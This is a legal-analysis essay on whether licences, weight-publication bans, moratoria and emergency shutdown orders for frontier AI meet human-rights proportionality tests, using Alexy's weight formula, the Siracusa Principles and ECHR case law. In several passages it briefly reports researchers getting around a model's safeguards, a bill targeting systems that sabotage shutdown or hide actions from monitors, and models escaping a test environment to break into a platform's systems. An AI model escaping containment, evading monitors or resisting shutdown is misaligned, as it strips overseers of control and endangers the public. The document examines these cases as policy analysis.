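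A licensing requirement can stop a run before it begins, because the authority can refuse permission or demand better security first. The value of licensing depends on whether officials can tell a dangerous run from a harmless one. If they can, there is little reason for the moratorium, which stops both. If they can't, the authority will either approve every run or refuse every run, and refusing every run amounts to an undeclared moratorium.

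The moratorium is therefore easiest to defend if nobody yet has a reliable way to test whether developers could lose control of a model. Audits and licences depend on such tests, so neither would then serve the purpose as well as a halt. But the government would have to use the two years to develop the tests, or the same danger would return when the halt ended. It would also have to consider whether developers would move their training runs to a neighbouring country. If they did, the moratorium would restrict people at home and hardly protect them. It would then fail Borowski's requirement that a measure at least promote its purpose, because it would only have moved the danger. An agreement among the main AI-producing countries would answer this objection, and so would evidence that developers cannot easily move.

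The ban on publishing model weights already allows developers to sell access from their own computers, so that option does not count against it. Publishing weights after extra safety training would be an equally good alternative only if downloaders could not undo the training. A cleverer alternative is to control materials instead, by requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers are buying. These checks would limit nobody's expression and might stop many would-be attackers, whether or not they used AI. They would miss attackers who had their own equipment or bought from a careless supplier abroad, so they would probably work less well alone than combined with the ban. Still, a government that had never tried such checks would find it hard to argue that its ban was the least restrictive option.

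The rule applies to the details of a measure as well as to the choice between measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", but supports using it mainly to find models that might need closer scrutiny. The licence should therefore require a short examination of any run above the threshold, and a full one only if the first finds something worrying. The developer of a large weather model would then lose only a few weeks. Subjecting every run above the threshold to the same year of questions would restrict many people more than the law's purpose requires. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests that regulators could adjust the scope of their rules as the number of covered models grows, which would make the burden more proportionate and leave officials more time for the models that matter.

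### Putting the danger and the restriction on one scale

Even if no gentler measure would work as well, paragraph 10 still requires the limitation to be proportionate to its aim. The Principles do not explain how to compare things as different as a researcher's freedom and a danger that may not exist. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy made the best-known attempt to describe such a comparison, based largely on decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. His method can only clarify what a proportionality argument about AI would have to contain, because the Human Rights Committee does not use it.

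Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from the idea that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He grades the harm and the importance as light, moderate or serious. For example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated compulsory health warnings on cigarettes as a light interference with manufacturers' freedom to do business and the health risks of smoking as serious, so the warnings were easy to justify. A total ban on tobacco would have been a serious interference.

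Courts can apply the same grades without financial figures or medical statistics. A satirical magazine called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a lower court ordered it to pay him damages. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression. It found that "born Murderer", which was part of a running joke, had done the officer only light or moderate harm, so damages for it were disproportionate. It upheld the damages for "cripple" because it found that this insult had seriously humiliated him.

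Alexy then gives the grades numbers, 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious, and adds two further factors. One is abstract weight, which is how much a right matters in general, before anyone looks at the case. The other is the reliability of the claims on each side, because a state needs more certainty for a heavier interference. Reliable claims score 1, plausible ones 1/2, and those that are merely not evidently false 1/4. The weight formula puts all this together:

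**Relative weight of the right = (interference with the right × its abstract weight × reliability) ÷ (harm if the state does not act × abstract weight of what it protects × reliability)**

If the answer is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is justified. An answer of exactly 1 is a tie.

Alexy's example of a tie is the German ban on cannabis. The ban certainly restricted liberty, and he treats the interference as moderate, which gives 2 × 1. The legislature believed cannabis seriously endangered health and society, but the court found the evidence uncertain and the belief only plausible, which gives 4 × 1/2. Both products are 2, so the legislature was free to decide.

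A licence for training runs has the same arithmetic. It interferes moderately with developers' freedom, since careful ones can still train their models, and it certainly does so. Mass deaths would be a serious harm to the right to life. If the evidence of the danger is plausible but unproven, and both rights have the same abstract weight, the calculation is:

**(2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1**

The result is a tie. The moratorium stops everybody, however careful they are, so its interference is arguably serious:

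**(4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 2**

The moratorium is therefore disproportionate. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the interference or the danger, and different grades would give different results. For example, researchers could still use existing models during the two years, which is a reason to grade the moratorium as a moderate interference. That grade would also produce a tie. A government could strengthen the case for it by exempting small experiments and safety research.

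The weights ban is probably a moderate interference, because developers can still sell access and the public can still use the model. The evidence for it may be stronger than the evidence for the licence, since a test of whether one model helps with pathogens could be more reliable than a general belief about all models above a threshold. With fully reliable evidence, the result would be (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1), or 1/2, and the ban would be justified.

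### Who wins a tie

Borowski writes that the usual definition of proportionality favours the government when the interference and the protection weigh the same, since a measure is disproportionate only if the interference outweighs the protection. He adds that lawyers could decide such ties for the other side without changing the structure of the test. The Siracusa Principles give reasons to do so, because they put the burden of justification on the state and require limitation clauses to be interpreted in favour of the right. A licence that the German court would uphold in a tie might therefore fail under the Principles.

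The German rule also relies on democracy. *Principios formales* (Alexy, 2014) argues that if a legislature could restrict rights only when it was certain of the facts, it could hardly legislate on trade, security or the environment, where certainty is rare. Alexy lets an elected legislature act with less certainty because it has the authority to make important decisions for society. In the cannabis case, one judge thought the danger was minimal. If the harm is light, the calculation becomes (2 × 1) ÷ (1 × 1/2), or 4, and the ban is unconstitutional. Alexy thinks the legislature could choose between the two estimates because both were plausible.

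His argument would help an elected parliament whose scientists disagree about AI. The parliament could require licences if it found the graver estimate plausible, or decide not to if it preferred the milder one. The argument gives much less help to an unelected government, or to a minister who bans training by decree. The Covenant applies to them too, which is another reason to doubt that a tie should always favour the state.

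Critics have objected to using the formula to decide which principle should prevail. *Una vez más*, a Spanish-language article on a rival version, argues that the underlying laws of balancing only limit what a legislature or court may decide, without determining which principle it should prefer. On that view, the useful result is the moratorium's 2, which marks a decision outside the limits, whereas the licence's 1 shows only that a parliament has a choice to make.

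### Extra weight for life

The analysis so far has given life and the restricted right equal abstract weight, but Alexy says that life weighs more in the abstract than a general freedom to act. Similarly, under paragraph 36 of the Siracusa Principles, "especial weight" should be given to rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency, including the right to life.

The paragraph provides weaker support than it appears to. It deals with conflicts between a right in the Covenant and one outside it, but the Covenant protects both expression and life. It is also only a recommendation, since it uses the word "should". Copies of the text also differ, and an unofficial one in Kazakhstan's legal database gives the extra weight to "rights not subject to limitations in the Covenant". Neither version specifies how much extra weight is appropriate. Doubling the weight is the smallest step on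 Alexy's scale, so it is a cautious way to test how much the issue matters.

With double weight for life, the licence scores (2 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × 1/2) = 1/2 and is justified. The moratorium scores (4 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × 1/2) = 1, so it now ties instead of failing. The table shows how the results change with the quality of the evidence.

| Evidence of the danger | Licence, equal weights | Licence, double weight for life | Moratorium, equal weights | Moratorium, double weight for life |
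|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (1) | 1/2: justified | 1/4: justified | 1: tie | 1/2: justified |
| Plausible (1/2) | 1: tie | 1/2: justified | 2: fails | 1: tie |
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 2: fails | 1: tie | 4: fails | 2: fails |

Improving the evidence by one grade has exactly the same effect as doubling the weight given to life. A government that wants a moratorium could therefore research the danger instead of arguing philosophically about how rights rank, and more judges would probably be willing to consider that case.

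### One death and human extinction

With reliable evidence of mass deaths and equal weights, the moratorium only ties in the table, which looks wrong. If a government knew that the next training run would kill a million people, surely it could stop training for two years without worrying about proportionality.

This happens because the scale ends at 4. Killing one person is already a serious interference with the right to life, so it scores 4, and killing everyone can't score more. A method that gives the same number to a fatal car accident and the end of humanity seems useless for catastrophic risk. This is the main objection to using the formula here, and Alexy's work offers some possible replies.

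He allows a finer scale of nine steps, from very light to very serious, with values that double at each step from 1 to 256. His example of the worst possible mismatch is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, which scores 256 ÷ 1. A two-year halt to training is less severe than life imprisonment, so it might rank as the least severe of the serious interferences, at 64. Mass death would rank at the top. With plausible evidence and equal weights, the moratorium, which failed on the three-step scale, would score (64 × 1) ÷ (256 × 1/2), or 1/2, and would be justified.

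The finer scale removes the strange result, but it is worrying that the answer changes when the facts have not. It also makes it easier to act on weak claims. A danger that is merely not evidently false would score 256 × 1/4, or 64, enough to tie with the moratorium. Alexy's 2014 article allows a reliability score as low as 1/16 if the moral and legal assumptions are as doubtful as the facts. Even with nine steps, however, the scale does not separate one death from extinction, unless a court is willing to treat a person's death as less than a very serious interference with her right to life.

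Alexy rejects much finer scales. He argues that people can understand a "moderately serious" interference but not a "seriously slightly moderate" one, and that judges cannot justify a grade they do not understand. This is sensible for ordinary cases but less persuasive here, because the difference between one death and eight billion is easy to understand.

One could also count people separately. Borowski describes an extended formula that adds the weights of principles on the same side. He is writing about different principles, but one could try treating each person's right to life as a separate item. On the three-step scale with plausible evidence, each person at risk would add 2. The moratorium's weight of 4 would then equal the danger to two people and be outweighed by the danger to three. Researchers would presumably want their rights added up too, so the dispute would partly become a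 comparison of headcounts.

Human rights lawyers have reason to hesitate before adding up people's claims, since rights are supposed to protect each person even when many others would gain from ignoring them. Philosophers call this the numbers problem. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) begins with a choice between saving one stranger and saving several, where the rescuer loses nothing either way. Nearly everyone would save the several, but no single person in the larger group has a stronger claim than the one who is left to die. Zhang tries to explain why numbers should matter without simply adding up the claims, and defends partial aggregation, which roughly means that claims can combine only if each is serious enough compared with the claim on the other side. On this view, a million headaches would not outweigh a life, but many threatened lives could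 certainly combine against a researcher's interest in training a larger model.

That approach fits catastrophic AI risk better than either the fixed scale or plain addition. It also makes the number of potential victims less important than it first seems. One person's claim not to be killed is stronger than anyone's claim to start a training run this year instead of in two years, so if starting now were certain to kill even one person, the state would be justified in requiring the delay. The size of the catastrophe matters mainly because the danger is uncertain, and a scale that ignores size gives the least guidance in uncertain cases.

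Alexy's most general reply is that the numbers only illustrate the real premises, which are judgments about how badly a measure interferes with a right, how important the competing aim is and how reliable the evidence is. A court could therefore say that extinction is graver than one death and give its reasons. That is true, but the formula then doesn't help with the point that most distinguishes AI catastrophe from other dangers.

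Some critics would abandon the weighing. Alexy quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that judges had no rational standards for it and did it either arbitrarily or by unreflective habit. Alexy answers that judges give reasons for their grades, and that others can challenge those reasons from the shared standpoint of the constitution. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, an article on conflicts of values in constitutional law, says that the criticism has practical force only if there are convincing alternatives. One alternative it examines is a proportionality test without the final weighing. Under that test, the moratorium would be lawful whenever no gentler measure worked as well, however severely it restricted freedom. People who distrust balancing because it lets governments override rights too easily should find that result uncomfortable, and paragraph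 10 does not allow it, because it makes proportionality part of necessity.

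## Review, time limits and emergency powers

A restriction that is proportionate when a legislature passes it may later become disproportionate. Under Alexy's formula, one step up or down in the quality of the evidence can decide whether a moratorium is lawful, and evidence about AI models changes within months. For ordinary limitations, the Siracusa Principles deal with this mainly by giving people a right to challenge the restriction. They set much stricter rules for emergencies, which matter because a government frightened by AI may think emergency powers would let it do more.

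### Challenge and remedy

Paragraph 8 of the Siracusa Principles requires every limitation to be open to challenge and to a remedy against "its abusive application". Paragraph 18 also requires the law to provide safeguards and effective remedies against the abusive imposition of a limitation. A developer must therefore be able to argue both that an authority misused its licensing power and that the legislature should never have granted that power.

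A developer refused a licence must be able to appeal to a body that is independent of the licensing authority and can overturn the refusal. The appeal must also be quick, because a judgment that arrives after the developer's chips are out of date provides little remedy. The ban on publishing weights should normally stay in force during the appeal, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

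A moratorium gives developers less to appeal against because no official makes a decision about a particular company. A researcher could dispute whether her model counts as a frontier model, but if it plainly does, she can only challenge the statute. Paragraph 18 requires some way for her to bring that challenge.

Most of these safeguards were missing when the US government restricted two AI models in June 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The controls lasted from 12 to 30 June.

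The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. The government disclosed no specific threat, and the public had never seen the criteria for such an order. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things. An independent reviewer could have tested that claim by giving those models the same tasks. Instead, Anthropic and the government negotiated an agreement in private, which, as the Atlantic Council points out, gives the next company no clear guidance.

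Few judges could assess such a claim without help, so an appeal body needs its own technical experts. The International Commission of Jurists' *Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies* (2023) offer a model. They require that independent scientific bodies, including people with diverse scientific opinions, review the risk assessment behind a measure. This would be harder to arrange for AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. A panel could still draw on academics and former employees, provided they declared their interests and could test the model themselves.

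### Expiry and renewal

The Siracusa Principles set no time limit on ordinary limitations, but the state has to justify them and can hardly do so with outdated evidence. The stricter 2023 principles require limitations to be temporary and require governments to lift a measure as soon as continuous review no longer supports it, for example because a less restrictive alternative has appeared.

Those rules suit epidemics because epidemics end. Few people think human rights law requires the licensing of aircraft or medicines to expire, and the licensing of training runs could reasonably be permanent too, as long as somebody regularly reviewed the compute threshold and the conditions. Monitoring cloud customers might need its own expiry date, because the 2023 principles require surveillance powers to have "sunset clauses", which end them automatically on a fixed date.

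The moratorium needs an expiry date, but it is harder to decide what evidence should be enough to renew it. If the legislature could renew it only after frontier models caused new harm, a moratorium that prevented such harm would have to lapse. But the moratorium might never end if the legislature could renew it whenever nobody had proved that new models were safe.

A better condition would be based on the main argument for the moratorium, the lack of reliable tests for loss of control. Before the two years ended, independent experts would report on whether such tests existed, and the moratorium would lapse unless the legislature read the report and voted to continue it. The state would therefore have to justify any extension. The moratorium must also let researchers study existing models, because otherwise they couldn't produce the evidence needed to decide whether to renew it.

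A deadlocked legislature could let the moratorium lapse while the danger was as great as ever. A single automatic extension of a few weeks would reduce that risk without making the halt permanent.

### Evidence that the challenger cannot see

A right of appeal is of little use to a developer who doesn't know the reasons for the decision against it. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes a US order of 2 June 2026 that asks companies to let the government examine certain models before release. A classified benchmark of cyber capability determines which models the order covers. The scheme is voluntary, so it probably limits nobody's rights, but a compulsory licence based on the same benchmark would be difficult to challenge. The government would still have fair reasons for keeping the tests secret.

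Judges have dealt with a similar problem in terrorism cases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. They could appeal to a special court that saw all the evidence, though they and their own lawyers saw only the "open" part. Another lawyer, called a special advocate, saw the secret part and argued for the detainee, but could not normally speak to him after reading it.

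In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that special advocates could make up for some of the secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give them useful instructions. For example, a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place and time can offer an alibi without knowing who informed on him. Five detainees lost on this point because the open allegations against them named particular equipment, documents or meetings. Of the four who won, two had been told little more than that they were accused of belonging to extremist groups. The other two knew about the money they had allegedly raised, but the government had withheld the evidence linking it to terrorism.

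By the same reasoning, an authority could not tell a developer only that secret tests had found its model dangerous. It could say that the model had helped people without training in biology to complete a specific stage in making a pathogen, and how often, while keeping the test questions secret. The developer could then test for that ability itself, so it could answer the allegation more easily than a detainee trying to prove where he was two years earlier. The developer might also be entitled to less disclosure. The European Court of Human Rights required almost the same guarantees as in a criminal trial because the men faced long and apparently indefinite detention, whereas the developer would lose only permission to train or publish a model.

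An expert panel cannot replace the court, however useful its advice. In *Chahal*, an earlier case that the judgment discusses, a panel chaired by a senior judge saw all the secret evidence against a man facing deportation. The panel did not count as a court, partly because the man had no right to a lawyer before it and the minister could ignore its advice.

Sometimes the confidential evidence belongs to a company. Suppose the university group that wants to study a model challenges a ban on publishing its weights, and the main evidence for the ban is the developer's own test results. Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding evidence than national security, so a court could let the group's lawyers and experts read the results if they promised not to reveal them. Without that access, only the developer could contest the ban effectively, and it might not want to.

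### Emergency orders and derogations

A law can call something an emergency without suspending any treaty duty. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a powerful AI system. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, possible triggers include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials could first require the company to disable one capability.

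If such an order limits a Covenant right, it is an ordinary limitation, and paragraphs 8 and 18 apply to it. Those paragraphs would matter a great deal in practice. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, so a company that refused to comply for a week while it challenged the order could owe up to $140 million. The policy analyst Adam Thierer told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it.

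California officials have recommended a similar power, with clearer rules for review. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, under the November 2026 proposal, an order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The proposal has no legal force unless the legislature adopts it.

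A derogation is a much bigger step and requires, under paragraph 39 of the Siracusa Principles, an exceptional and "actual or imminent" danger that threatens the life of the nation. The danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also threaten people's physical integrity, the country's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. An AI system that was disabling hospitals and power grids across the country would qualify. Mass unemployment caused by AI would not qualify by itself, because under paragraph 41 economic difficulties alone cannot justify a derogation.

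The state must officially proclaim the emergency, so a speech is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the US Senate on 2 December 2026, but he did not invoke any legal power, as the Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* acknowledges. Once the state has proclaimed an emergency, paragraph 51 of the Siracusa Principles limits the severity, duration and geographic scope of each measure to what is strictly necessary. Paragraph 55 requires the legislature to review the need for the measures promptly and periodically, and paragraph 56 gives people affected by them an effective remedy.

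A government that met all these conditions would gain little from derogating. Paragraph 53 of the Siracusa Principles rules out a derogation where ordinary limitations would be adequate. In General Comment 29 (2001, reprinted in *General Comments and Recommendations*), the UN Human Rights Committee similarly considers the ordinary power to restrict movement or assembly generally sufficient, even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. A state can adopt a training licence, a publication ban or a moratorium as an ordinary limitation. It can also seize a data centre without restricting any Covenant right, since the Covenant does not protect property.

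A government probably cannot justify suspending article 19 to deal with loss of control. It might try to, because loss of control fits awkwardly within the grounds that article 19 lists for restricting expression, and the Covenant's emergency clause has no such list. But one of the listed grounds, protecting the rights of others, is probably adequate for restricting a model that could kill people, and paragraph 53 forbids derogation when an ordinary restriction would be adequate.

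Under paragraph 58 of the Siracusa Principles, states may not suspend the right to life "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation", and General Comment 29 treats all of article 6 as non-derogable. The duty to protect life therefore continues in an emergency. For instance, a government could not declare an emergency over a rival country's AI programme and then stop protecting its people from dangerous models at home.

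Paragraph 58 does not give a state unlimited power to restrict other rights in order to save lives. Under General Comment 29, the state must still show that each emergency measure is strictly required.

### Whether a future catastrophe can be imminent

Suppose a government proclaims an emergency and halts all frontier training before any catastrophe has happened. Under paragraph 54, each emergency measure must address an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and the state may not impose it "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Opponents could argue that the halt fails this test because the danger seems only potential. No AI model has yet killed people on a mass scale, experts disagree about whether one will, and no one can say when.

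The rule also guards against pretexts for repression. A predicted catastrophe is an effective pretext because a government can always say that it is still to come. General Comment 29 requires emergency measures to be "exceptional and temporary", but a government that relied on such a prediction might never have to end the emergency.

The reply is that some dangers cannot be stopped once they have begun. An AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world might be beyond human control before it harmed anyone. If the state had to wait until deaths were near, it would act too late to prevent them. On this view, imminence should depend on when the last chance to prevent the harm will pass. If astronomers discovered that an asteroid would hit the Earth in three years, and the only rocket that could deflect it had to leave this month, few people would say it was premature to declare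 an emergency.

Paragraph 54 leaves some room for this reply. It excludes measures taken "merely" on an apprehension, so good evidence of a specific danger might be enough. The list of dangers is also joined by "or", which suggests that a clear danger need not be imminent. But this helps the government little, because paragraph 39 requires an actual or imminent danger before a state can derogate.

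The asteroid comparison also makes the government's case look stronger than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but the experts who worry most about AI cannot show which training run would be the last chance to prevent a disaster. A government could claim that every new model was that last chance.

In *A. and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights had to decide what imminence means because Britain had derogated from the European Convention to detain terrorism suspects. The Court quoted paragraphs 39, 40 and 54 of the Siracusa Principles in its judgment. The detainees argued that the emergency was neither actual nor imminent, and al-Qaeda had carried out no attack on British territory when the government derogated. The Court accepted that the government could fear an "imminent" attack, in the sense that one might come without warning at any time, and held that a state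 did not have to "wait for disaster to strike" before acting.

That rejects the strictest version of the argument from paragraph 54, under which the catastrophe must already have begun. It gives less support to a halt on training. In 2001, the British government did not know when an attack might come, but it knew that al-Qaeda was willing and able to kill thousands of people, because the group had just done so in the United States. The government also gave the courts evidence of attacks planned against Britain. People disagree about whether future AI models will have that ability at all.

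The nearest AI equivalent so far is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which experimental models left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It makes some loss-of-control scenarios harder to dismiss, but it did not threaten the life of a nation.

The judgment would help a government more if a terrorist group had stolen a model and reliable tests had shown that the model could guide the group through making a pathogen. The group might attack at any time, and the government would not have to wait for the first infections before acting. The danger could also be imminent, even if nobody had died, if a system had escaped its developer's control and was gaining access to critical infrastructure. This reasoning does not cover a moratorium on models that no one has built, unless the government has unusually specific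 evidence about what the next model would do.

The Court was also more lenient than other institutions might be. It gives governments a "wide margin of appreciation", largely deferring to their judgment about whether an emergency exists. Paragraph 57 of the Siracusa Principles is less deferential, since under it the national authorities' judgment on whether a measure is strictly required is not conclusive. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had also been stricter about Britain's derogation. He did not accept general appeals to an increased risk of terrorism and wanted detailed information showing a real and imminent danger.

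The Court agreed that there was an emergency but ruled against Britain. It found the detentions disproportionate because the law applied only to foreigners, although British citizens posed the same kind of threat. The order against Fable 5 also singled out foreign nationals, including people living in the United States. Although the order was not a derogation, paragraph 9 of the Principles prohibits discriminatory limitations as well. A government defending such an order would have to explain why a foreign engineer in California was more dangerous than an American colleague.

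Paragraph 54 governs only derogations, so it does not prevent a state from adopting a licence, a publication ban or even a moratorium as an ordinary limitation. The state's duty to protect life also begins at a lower threshold, when a threat is reasonably foreseeable. But if a moratorium fails the test for ordinary limitations, the government cannot justify it by proclaiming an emergency, because the emergency rules require stronger evidence that the danger is near.

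### What Covid-19 showed

By 5 May 2020, states had notified human rights institutions of 36 derogations over Covid-19, according to the International Law Association's *Interim Report, Committee on Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (2020), which called the number of declarations and derogations over a single situation unprecedented. Other governments took drastic measures without notifying anyone. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Statement on derogations from the Covenant in connection with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), adopted on 24 April, told them to give notice immediately.

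The Committee accepted that states had to take effective measures to protect life and that some might need to derogate temporarily. But it repeated that they should not derogate if ordinary limitations would achieve their aims. It added that states could also reasonably limit personal liberty and privacy, even though the articles on those rights list no permitted grounds for limiting them. It asked governments to replace bans, where possible, with rules that let an activity continue safely, such as physical distancing. The equivalent for AI would be to replace a moratorium with licences as soon as reliable tests existed.

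*Global Health & Human Rights*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, reports that Egypt, Russia, Venezuela and others arrested health workers and journalists who criticised the official response to the pandemic, while China manipulated its surveillance app to limit activists' movement. Officials could similarly abuse a system for monitoring large computations if it also let them see what a dissident group was doing with its computers. The Committee treated free expression and public debate as safeguards against such abuses, which is a reason to protect criticism of an AI restriction even while it is in force.

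The pandemic is a much less useful guide to how early a state may act, because people were already dying when most governments proclaimed emergencies. The 2023 principles do cover early action. More than 150 people helped draft them over three years, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Introduction to the Symposium* (2023). When the evidence about a serious danger to life or health is inconclusive, the principles allow precautionary measures, provided that the state chooses the least restrictive one that gives enough protection. The public must help decide whether the danger is serious, and the government must publish its reasons and keep reviewing the evidence.

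The precautionary rule covers only threats involving an illness or medical condition, so it could apply to a pathogen designed with AI but not to an AI system that escaped human control. It also does not relax the conditions for a derogation. Even so, it shows that experts who had just watched governments abuse emergency powers were still willing to let governments act before the science was settled.

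In the United States, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law during the pandemic that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published in October 2026, criticizes such reforms for coming only after governors had used the powers, and proposes that states set limits for AI emergencies now. It would require an objective finding that others can verify to trigger emergency powers, so neither public anxiety nor an AI company's unexamined internal warning would be enough on its own. Paragraph 43 of the Siracusa Principles already requires countries to set their procedures for proclaiming an emergency before one occurs.

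## What the duty to protect life requires

Article 6 of the Covenant sets out the duty to protect life in one sentence: "This right shall be protected by law." In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee interprets this as requiring much more than a law against murder. For nearly thirty years, courts have also been deciding what a similar duty requires of police forces, city councils and ministries. Most of these decisions come from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies an almost identical sentence in Article 2 of the European Convention. They do not bind the Committee, but General Comment 36 cites several of them.

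### The duty in General Comment 36

Under paragraph 7, the duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations, and a state can violate article 6 even if nobody dies. The Committee cites *Chongwe v. Zambia*, in which police shot an opposition politician, who survived. Because the state's own officers fired, the case is weak authority against a government that merely failed to stop somebody else. But the rule makes sense there too, since officials who ignore cracks in a dam are careless whether or not it fails. A government could therefore breach its duty before an AI model had killed anyone, provided the threat was reasonably foreseeable, which is a separate dispute about evidence.

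Paragraph 18 requires a legal framework, including "any appropriate laws or other measures" against foreseeable threats from private persons and entities. Paragraph 20 lists crimes that the law must prohibit, including negligent homicide and terrorist attacks. Most countries already prohibit these, so a terrorist who used an AI model to make a pathogen would be breaking the law almost anywhere. But criminal law relies on the threat of punishment, which cannot deter a system that has escaped its developers or a terrorist who expects to die. Paragraph 19 matters more for AI because it requires institutions and procedures to prevent deaths as well as to punish killers.

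Paragraph 21 requires states to exercise due diligence, but the measures required may not impose disproportionate burdens "on them", meaning on the states. An AI company therefore cannot use this phrase to object to what a safety rule costs it. A government might argue that halting AI development would burden the state by reducing its tax revenue or weakening it against a rival. That would extend the idea beyond its usual use, because the European Court has applied its own version mainly to public priorities and resources, such as police time.

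Paragraph 21 also requires adequate protection, "including continuous supervision", against deaths caused by private hospitals, transport companies and security firms. The Committee cites an Inter-American case about a patient who died in a private psychiatric clinic in Brazil. An inspection on the day the clinic opened would not have protected him. Supervision of an AI company would also have to be continuous, because the company may replace its most capable model several times a year.

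Paragraph 26 extends the duty to general conditions in society, such as gun violence, industrial accidents and life-threatening diseases. States should also prepare disaster plans, where necessary, for events such as earthquakes, radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". A plan for a cyberattack is useful whether a foreign army, a criminal gang or an AI system is responsible, because in every case hospitals need generators and paper records, and somebody needs the authority to disconnect a network.

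The European Court of Human Rights' guide to environmental cases (2025) describes a 2023 judgment on what such preparation involved for earthquakes in Turkey. Nobody can stop an earthquake, but local authorities must enforce building standards and national authorities must inspect existing buildings. The state must also inform the public about the danger and prepare a crisis plan covering everything a devastating earthquake would require.

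Paragraph 26 is weaker than the paragraphs before it because it mostly uses "should" where they use "must" or refer to an obligation. Disaster plans also offer limited protection against catastrophic AI risk, because they save lives only after something has gone wrong, and in the worst case nobody would be left to carry them out.

Finally, paragraph 67 allows a public emergency to affect the scope of the measures a state must take. It does not specify whether an emergency widens or narrows that scope, and presumably an emergency can do either. During a pandemic, a government may have few officials to spare for inspecting AI companies. If an AI system were attacking the power grid, the same government would have to do far more than usual. In both cases, the government must keep investigating deaths and providing remedies, because a derogation may not diminish rights that support article 6.

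### Four cases

The Committee's notes cite *Osman v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court decided in 1998. Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, became obsessed with a teenage pupil, Ahmet Osman, and changed his own surname to Osman. Over the following months, somebody vandalised the family's home and car. The police knew about much of this. In March 1988, Paget-Lewis shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father.

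The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) sets out the test from *Osman v. the United Kingdom*. Under this test, the authorities breach their duty if they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The Osmans lost because the Court found no decisive stage at which the police knew or should have known that the family's lives were at such risk. The Court did not want to impose an impossible burden on police forces, which have limited resources, cannot predict how people will behave and must respect the rights of suspects.

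Later judgments made clear that this is a duty of effort, so authorities who respond properly do not violate the Convention even if the victim dies. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a domestic violence case, the Court warned against judging officials with hindsight but treated adequately assessing the risk as part of the duty. A government that never examined dangerous AI models could not use its ignorance as a defence if a proper examination would have revealed the danger.

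The leading judgment on dangerous activities is the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, from 2004. Thousands of people lived in slums around a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991, experts appointed by a local court reported that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. Local councils applied to have the report set aside, and the city council opposed an attempt to close the site temporarily. On 28 April 1993, the methane exploded and the waste slid onto the houses below, killing 39 people, including nine relatives of the man who brought the case.

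Turkey argued that he had knowingly built his house illegally beside the tip, and that clearing the slums would have been inhumane and enormously expensive. The Court replied that the authorities had let the family live there undisturbed for about five years, taxed them and supplied them with public services. It accepted that judges should not choose a city's housing policy, but found that the council could have installed a gas-extraction system in time without diverting excessive resources. It therefore held that Turkey had violated the right to life.

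The Court also criticised the prosecution that followed the explosion. Two mayors received suspended fines worth about €9.70 for neglecting their duties, and the criminal court left open whether the authorities were responsible for the deaths. When a dangerous activity kills people, the state must hold an independent investigation that can lead to criminal penalties if its findings justify them.

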